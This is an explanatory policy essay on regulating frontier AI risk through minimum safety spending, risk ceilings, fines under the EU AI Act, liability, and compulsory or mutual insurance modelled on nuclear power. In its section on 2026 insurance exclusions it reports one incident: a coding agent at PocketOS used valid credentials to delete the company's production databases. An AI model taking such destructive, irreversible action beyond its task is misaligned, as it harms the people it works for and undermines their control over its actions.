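Because safety is hard to measure, some proposals set a minimum for spending on it. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

A binding minimum share works rather like a levy on capability research. If a quarter of the research budget must go to safety, a developer has to spend another $1 on safety for every $3 it adds to capability research. This makes capability research a third more expensive, but the extra money goes to the developer's own safety work. In Gan's racing model, a 25% safety share achieves much less by itself than when combined with a common pace.

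It is difficult to decide what counts as safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests avoiding the problem by requiring developers to publish the research they do with a set share of their compute. At least 25% of compute would go to published research, 70% to serving outside customers, and the remaining 5% could go to capability research. A developer that used the published share to improve its products would fund all of the work while its rivals got the results free. Auditors would mainly check that the research had been published and would not need to judge each project's purpose.

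Requiring publication can also hinder safety work. Researchers may avoid testing the newest models if they would have to reveal how those models work, and tests on older models may be less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and let auditors approve others. It would start with a share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if developers used it all for capabilities, and raise the share once the rules worked.

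The best-known voluntary share, OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its existing compute, failed. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged the compute to a new "Superalignment" team led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and planned to spread it over four years. In May 2024, both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and never gave it anything close to 20%.

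Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the pledged compute would soon have been a small share of its total. If the company's compute doubled every six months, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 1.25% of the total after two years and less than 0.1% after four. The pledge also had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could postpone using most of the compute and still claim to be on course. No outsider checked the pledge, and there was no penalty for breaking it. A legal minimum should be based on each year's actual compute, and developers should have to report every few months.

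### A ceiling on estimated risk

The AI Futures Project regards minimum shares as an imperfect proxy for its aim of lowering risk. It would prefer to limit risk directly, although this would take longer to prepare. Several outside assessors would get the same access to a developer's systems as its employees, and each would estimate the chance that the developer causes an existential catastrophe in a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights for every developer, and require it to stay below a ceiling such as 1% a month.

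A developer could meet a risk ceiling in whatever way was cheapest, such as slowing down, monitoring its models more closely, withdrawing a model that had behaved badly, or using a less efficient design that people understood better. It could also go faster when it had good evidence that this was safe. A fixed limit on research compute offers none of this flexibility, and most of the delay it causes comes early, when models are less dangerous and extra time is worth less.

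The paper acknowledges that its example of 1% is alarmingly high, and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. If three developers each ran a 1% risk every month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 60%. The 1% figure comes from a scenario in which full-speed development carries a 75% risk and the lowest risk the United States could achieve without losing its lead over China is about 40%.

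The average may also depend heavily on one assessor. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put a developer's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%. The average is 1.9%, which exceeds the limit, but without the third assessor it would be 0.3%. Developers would put most of their effort into persuading or discrediting the most pessimistic assessor. A median would be harder to sway, but it would ignore a lone assessor who had noticed something the others had missed.

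The AI Futures Project adds that assessors may be wrong, that a monthly limit gives developers little reason to fund research that takes years to produce results, and that a government could use assessors' subjective judgments to punish a company it dislikes. Existing outside reviews of AI companies don't yet provide the numerical estimates that the scheme needs.

Two other proposals deal with parts of the problem. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that AI systems read each developer's code, training runs and research notes and independently estimate the probability of specific disasters up to a year ahead. These systems could produce estimates much more often than human assessors can, but those built on frontier models may share the faults of the models they assess. ARI (2026), the group that proposed the 25% tax credit, published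 a framework in August under which the government would accredit the outside verifiers and eventually assign one to each area of risk, so that developers couldn't choose a lenient one. The government would also reset binding standards on a fixed cycle, much as Ofgem resets price controls.

### When a ceiling conflicts with a deadline

A country that limits risk may also want to limit delay, so that a rival doesn't overtake it. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on risk and a maximum delay of 12 months. That depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

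Gan uses the same scenario of an 18-month takeoff with a 75% risk. The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three developers. Without any safety research, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous to meet it. Researchers would therefore have to halve the danger 5.8 times. The shortest time in which they could do so is

ln(57) / *m*

where *m* is the rate at which safety knowledge grows when developers devote all their compute to it. Gan fits *m* to the AI Futures Project's judgments and gets 0.236 a month, so that each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes about 17. The regulator has 30 months, made up of the 18-month takeoff and the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the task takes more than 30 months and no rule can keep both promises.

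If research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, one plan is sure to work in the model. Developers spend the first year entirely on safety, then follow their original development path a year late. By then their compute has quadrupled, so research that would have taken half their compute a year earlier takes only an eighth, and the rest goes to safety. At the 69% level, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. If productivity is between 57% and 69% of the assumed level, Gan can't say whether any plan would work.

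The plan would be very hard to carry out, because customers would get no service for 30 months. Gan puts the loss at 13% of the value of five years' service, but few developers could survive that long without revenue. If a regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, developers would need to stop for only seven and a half months and could then serve customers with 39% of their compute, which would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1%. Better evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore be valuable even if it didn't improve the research.

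All this assumes that what researchers learn from early models also protects against later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as models improve, the plan fails even at the productivity Gan assumes. As in the racing model, the scenario is not a forecast.

In the scenario, a minimum-share rule that sends 25% of compute to safety and only 7.7% to capability research always causes a one-year delay, but the risk depends on how well safety research works. If that research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with dangerous models. A risk ceiling keeps the risk steady but lets the delay vary. The delay is 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

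Weitzman's criterion favours a ceiling if harm rises steeply with risk, but here the harm from delay may also jump once a rival takes the lead. A regulator that sets limits on both risk and delay should therefore say in advance which it will relax if they conflict. Otherwise developers will expect it to relax the risk ceiling whenever a rival gets close, and will have less reason to prepare to meet it.

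## Fines and insurance that charge for expected harm

A government that can't estimate risk well enough to set a ceiling could make developers pay for breaking safety rules or causing harm. Careful developers would largely avoid these fines and damages, whereas they would still owe a compute levy. But regulators miss breaches and disasters are rare, so a developer may not expect to pay. Compulsory insurance is meant to solve this by charging developers before anything goes wrong.

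### When a fine deters

A fine deters a breach if

probability of detection × fine > saving from non-compliance

Suppose a developer has a turnover of $50 billion and the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion. If the regulator detects one breach in ten, the expected fine is $150 million. On average, the developer would lose money by skipping safety tests that cost $100 million but gain by skipping tests that cost $200 million. At the same detection rate, New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation amounts to an expected fine of $100,000.

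The expected fine is as high as $150 million only if the regulator imposes the maximum on every developer it catches. If it fines half of them, and the average fine is a third of the maximum, the expected fine drops to $25 million.

The saving also includes the value of any time the developer gains. In the earlier example of five evenly matched developers racing for a $100 billion prize, a month's lead was worth about $1.2 billion. To deter a developer from skipping tests to gain that month, the regulator would have to detect more than 80% of such breaches and impose the maximum fine every time.

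A fine that also charges for the expected harm may have to be much larger. Suppose skipping a test adds a 1% chance of an accident that costs outsiders $20 billion, so the expected harm is $200 million. At a detection rate of 10%, the fine would have to be $2 billion, which is above the maximum. If the developer paid only after an accident, it would have to pay the full $20 billion. Fining the breach imposes the same expected charge through a much smaller sum, which the developer is more likely to have, but it works only for dangers that the rules cover.

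### Fines under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A misleading answer can itself lead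 to a fine, and the Office can run its own evaluation of a model if the answers are insufficient. The Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider by early December 2026.

The Commission may prefer other measures. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could do more damage than a fine. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). If the developer in the example earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU, a ban would cost it about $1 billion a month in sales, and the loss would exceed the maximum fine after about six weeks.

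Politics could make any of these penalties less likely. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Researchers and civil-society groups have urged the Commission to use its powers early, because developers will otherwise stop taking them seriously.

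Detecting more breaches may be the cheapest way to strengthen the fines. The AI Office runs an anonymous reporting channel for developers' employees and contractors, who often know about a breach long before a regulator could. If their reports raised the detection rate from 10% to 30%, the expected fine in the example would triple to $450 million without a change in the law.

### Why liability weakens for the largest losses

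Liability makes a developer pay for harm even if no regulator foresaw the danger, but a company can't pay more than it has. Trout had treated this limit as the main reason for compulsory insurance, but then found that the largest technology companies could meet a $20 billion claim. He now thinks that racing, research spillovers and overconfidence distort developers' decisions more than a lack of assets does.

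But a catastrophe could cost far more than $20 billion. An accident that cost $1 trillion would bankrupt even a developer with $300 billion in assets, and the victims would recover less than a third of their losses.

Like the reactor owners Hausman studied, a developer with large future profits to protect may be more careful than its current assets suggest. But Trout cites a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which companies that mainly fear poor profits spend even less on safety than their lack of assets would suggest.

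Victims also have to prove who harmed them. If AI agents from several developers interact and bring down a payment system, each developer can blame the others, and Trout thinks courts would be unlikely to hold developers liable for many such harms under present law. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $20 billion of harm, but victims could prove the link only one time in four. The developer then expects to pay $5 million a year instead of $20 million. Recovering damages is even harder when the harm takes years to appear, because a responsible company may no longer exist by the time victims sue. Workers who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later.

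One remedy is strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed it for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer alone would be liable, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Victims would not have to work out whether to sue the developer, the cloud company or the business that used the model. But they would still have to trace the harm to a particular developer, and would need another source of compensation for losses above the limit.

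### How insurance changes a developer's choice

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a $20 billion accident. A safety measure that costs $12 million a year would halve that chance and so prevent $20 million of expected harm a year.

| Arrangement | What the developer saves each year by taking the measure |
|---|---|
| No insurance | $5 million |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | Nothing |
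| Fixed premium, but the developer pays the first $2 billion of a claim | $2 million |
| Full cover at a premium equal to the expected loss | $20 million |

The measure is worth its cost to the developer only under the last arrangement, where it cuts the annual premium from $40 million to $20 million. At a fixed premium, moral hazard makes the developer less careful than it would be without insurance. In the example, the developer will pay for the measure only if the premium reflects at least 60% of the reduction in risk.

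The developer wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily. The premium is $40 million, but without insurance the developer expects to lose only $10 million a year, because it can't lose more than its assets. The government would therefore have to make the cover compulsory.

A developer with more than $20 billion in assets already saves the full $20 million by taking the measure, even without insurance. A risk-based premium would give it no extra reason to do so, and a poorly designed one would weaken the reason it has. For rich developers, the case for insurance therefore depends on what insurers do besides charging premiums. They can inspect a company, require safety practices, refuse to cover it or pay for research that reduces everyone's losses.

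### When insurers make an industry safer

Trout asks whether an industry's companies take too little care without insurance, and whether insurers' efforts to prevent losses would outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. He concludes that insurance can help most with catastrophes that harm third parties, which competition does little to prevent.

Insurers make the most effort with a few large clients. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than the rest. Insurers also need stable law and clear rules on who is liable. Without them, an insurer may find it cheaper to help its client avoid lawsuits than accidents.

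Trout's comparisons with other industries are mixed:

| Industry | What insurers did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Funded crash tests, lobbied for airbags and monitored some drivers | Drivers who chose monitoring became 30% safer, but other research found strong evidence of moral hazard |
| Pollution | Insured companies against both frequent releases and disasters | Insurance seems to reduce large spills and tank leaks, but for frequent small releases it helps little or does harm |
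| Cybersecurity | Mostly offered low limits and excluded catastrophes; some hired lawyers who kept damaging findings secret | Clients faced less liability, but not always less risk |
| Terrorism | Withdrew affordable cover after the attacks of September 2001 and returned with government support | Companies could buy cover again, but the support seems to have made insurers less careful |

There is little strong evidence that insurance itself causes the improvements. Companies and drivers that choose close supervision are often careful already, and Trout finds few studies that reliably separate the effect of insurance from differences in who buys it.

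Insurers are bad at preventing crime and deliberate misuse, and some of the worst AI disasters could begin with someone using a model to make a weapon. An insurer could require the developer to build stronger safeguards, but it would have to keep up with attackers who change their methods.

Trout gives several reasons why insurers might still judge catastrophes better than developers do. They have longer experience of rare disasters and no stake in which developer wins the race. European rules also require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. But an accident with a yearly chance of 0.2%, or one in 500, could fall outside that requirement.

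He concedes that accurate premiums alone would not remove the advantage of moving first. In the examples above, the safety measure cuts the premium by $20 million a year, while a month's lead is worth $1.2 billion. An insurer would have more influence by refusing cover. If insurance were compulsory, a developer without it could not operate, so the insurer would in effect issue licences.

### Exclusions and new cover in 2026

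Until recently, many insurers paid for AI losses under policies that didn't mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. According to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, the broadest one excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that a narrower version keeps cover for physical harm.

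*“A-Eye” On Coverage* (Jones Day, 2026) points out that insurers can choose whether to use the exclusions, and that many AI losses still fall within older kinds of policy. But by September the main exclusion was on thousands of general liability policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were also spreading through policies that cover professional mistakes.

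Leading cyber insurers have instead added explicit AI cover, often with low limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million policy that might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Policies may also cover only break-ins. In April, a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, used valid credentials to delete the company's production databases, so such a policy might pay nothing.

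Insurers wrote many of the exclusions because they fear that one faulty model could harm thousands of policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies of $1 million each, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and rarely more than $130 million. If every policyholder uses the same model and all the claims come from its failure, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from one upstream failure.

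Most of these changes affect the businesses that use AI. A hospital without cover has a reason to demand a safer model or a promise of compensation, but the model's developer doesn't pay a higher premium. Insurers including Munich Re and several startups have sold policies designed for AI, but in 2025 Trout found that these covered only small and medium product accidents. He also thought it almost certain that existing policies excluded war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. The market therefore seems unlikely to provide catastrophe cover for developers unless governments require it.

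### Pooled cover in nuclear power

The American nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when no insurer would cover a power plant. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy insurance and promised government money for losses above what the insurance covered. Congress later replaced most of that promise with a second layer of cover, which all operators would pay for together after a major accident.

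If reactor owners owed up to $100 million for each of 100 reactors after an accident anywhere in the country, together they could provide $10 billion. Five AI developers would each have to owe $2 billion to provide the same amount, and the one that caused the accident might be unable to pay its share.

Private insurers cover the first layer jointly through American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on the findings. It was already operating before the Three Mile Island accident, so inspections by an insurer do not guarantee safety.

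After the accident, operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. An operator must join INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections now affect the premium. Trout regards this as an unusually successful case of self-regulation and thinks it shows that mutuals prevent losses better than insurers owned by outside investors.

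The comparison with AI is encouraging but imperfect. NEIL insures operators against lost income and damage to their own plants, which they already have good reason to avoid, whereas AI developers would need cover for harm to third parties. Safety also improved under a strict regulator and, as Hausman found, while safe operation was becoming more profitable, so it is hard to tell how much the mutual contributed.

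### A mutual for rival developers

Trout recommends an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and leads the main developers to a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual or, failing that, a joint venture between existing insurers. Developers could not satisfy the mandate with a "pure captive", an insurer that one company sets up to cover only itself.

A mutual insurer could pay for safety research that benefits every member, since all would gain from lower losses. Trout doubts that it would fund speculative new ways of building AI, because these might not make its members' existing products safer.

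It could also reduce the danger that one overconfident developer acts alone. Suppose five developers can each build the same dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 41%. If the model needed approval from three of the five, the chance would fall to about 0.9%. These figures assume that the developers' mistakes are independent, but developers that rely on the same tests may all make the same mistake.

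Premiums alone would take too long to build up enough money. If each of the five developers has a 0.2% yearly chance of a $20 billion accident, premiums equal to expected losses would raise $200 million a year, and the mutual would need a century to collect $20 billion. The chance of an accident in the first ten years is nearly 10%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests combining a mutual with catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. It also suggests spreading any liability that bankrupts one developer over the rest of the industry. But bond investors might demand a high return, because an AI disaster could damage their other investments at the same time.

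For disasters too large for any of these arrangements, Trout proposes that the government charge developers a premium that reflects their risk. He acknowledges that this would in effect be a Pigouvian tax, so setting it would require the same unknown probability as setting a compute levy. Governments also have a poor record of charging by risk, and the American nuclear and terrorism insurance schemes charge roughly flat rates.

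A private insurer without past losses to study faces the same uncertainty, so if experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred, estimates of a fair premium will too. Trout's review suggests that insurers can price a danger they have recognised, even with little data, but do badly with one they haven't imagined. They had not priced in the September 11 attacks or the long lockdowns of the Covid pandemic. A mutual can cope better with a premium that is too high, because it can return the surplus to its members. Safety depends more on whether the mutual's inspectors can tell which developers are more dangerous, so that it can charge them more.

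If members split every loss equally, each would bear only a fifth of the cost of its own accidents. The safety measure in the example would save the developer $4 million instead of $20 million. Each member would also pay a fifth of the others' losses, which would give it a new reason to watch them, but the mutual would still need risk-based premiums or the power to expel careless members.

Inspectors working for a mutual insurer would need to know about a developer's security weaknesses, failed tests and unreleased models, even though its rivals would be among the insurer's owners. To protect these secrets, the mutual could employ independent inspectors and give members only general warnings about what they find. Trout thinks a government-backed mutual could also protect developers from antitrust action over safety practices. That protection should not extend to members who use inspections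 to delay a rival or who deny insurance to a new competitor, so a regulator would have to hear appeals.

Members might also agree to keep bad news quiet. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and the case began to reveal damaging information about both. They settled under pressure from other nuclear operators. A mutual for AI developers should therefore have a legal duty to report serious dangers to the regulator. INPO mostly relied on peer pressure, but it once forced out the chief executive of a plant owner by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could revoke the company's licence.
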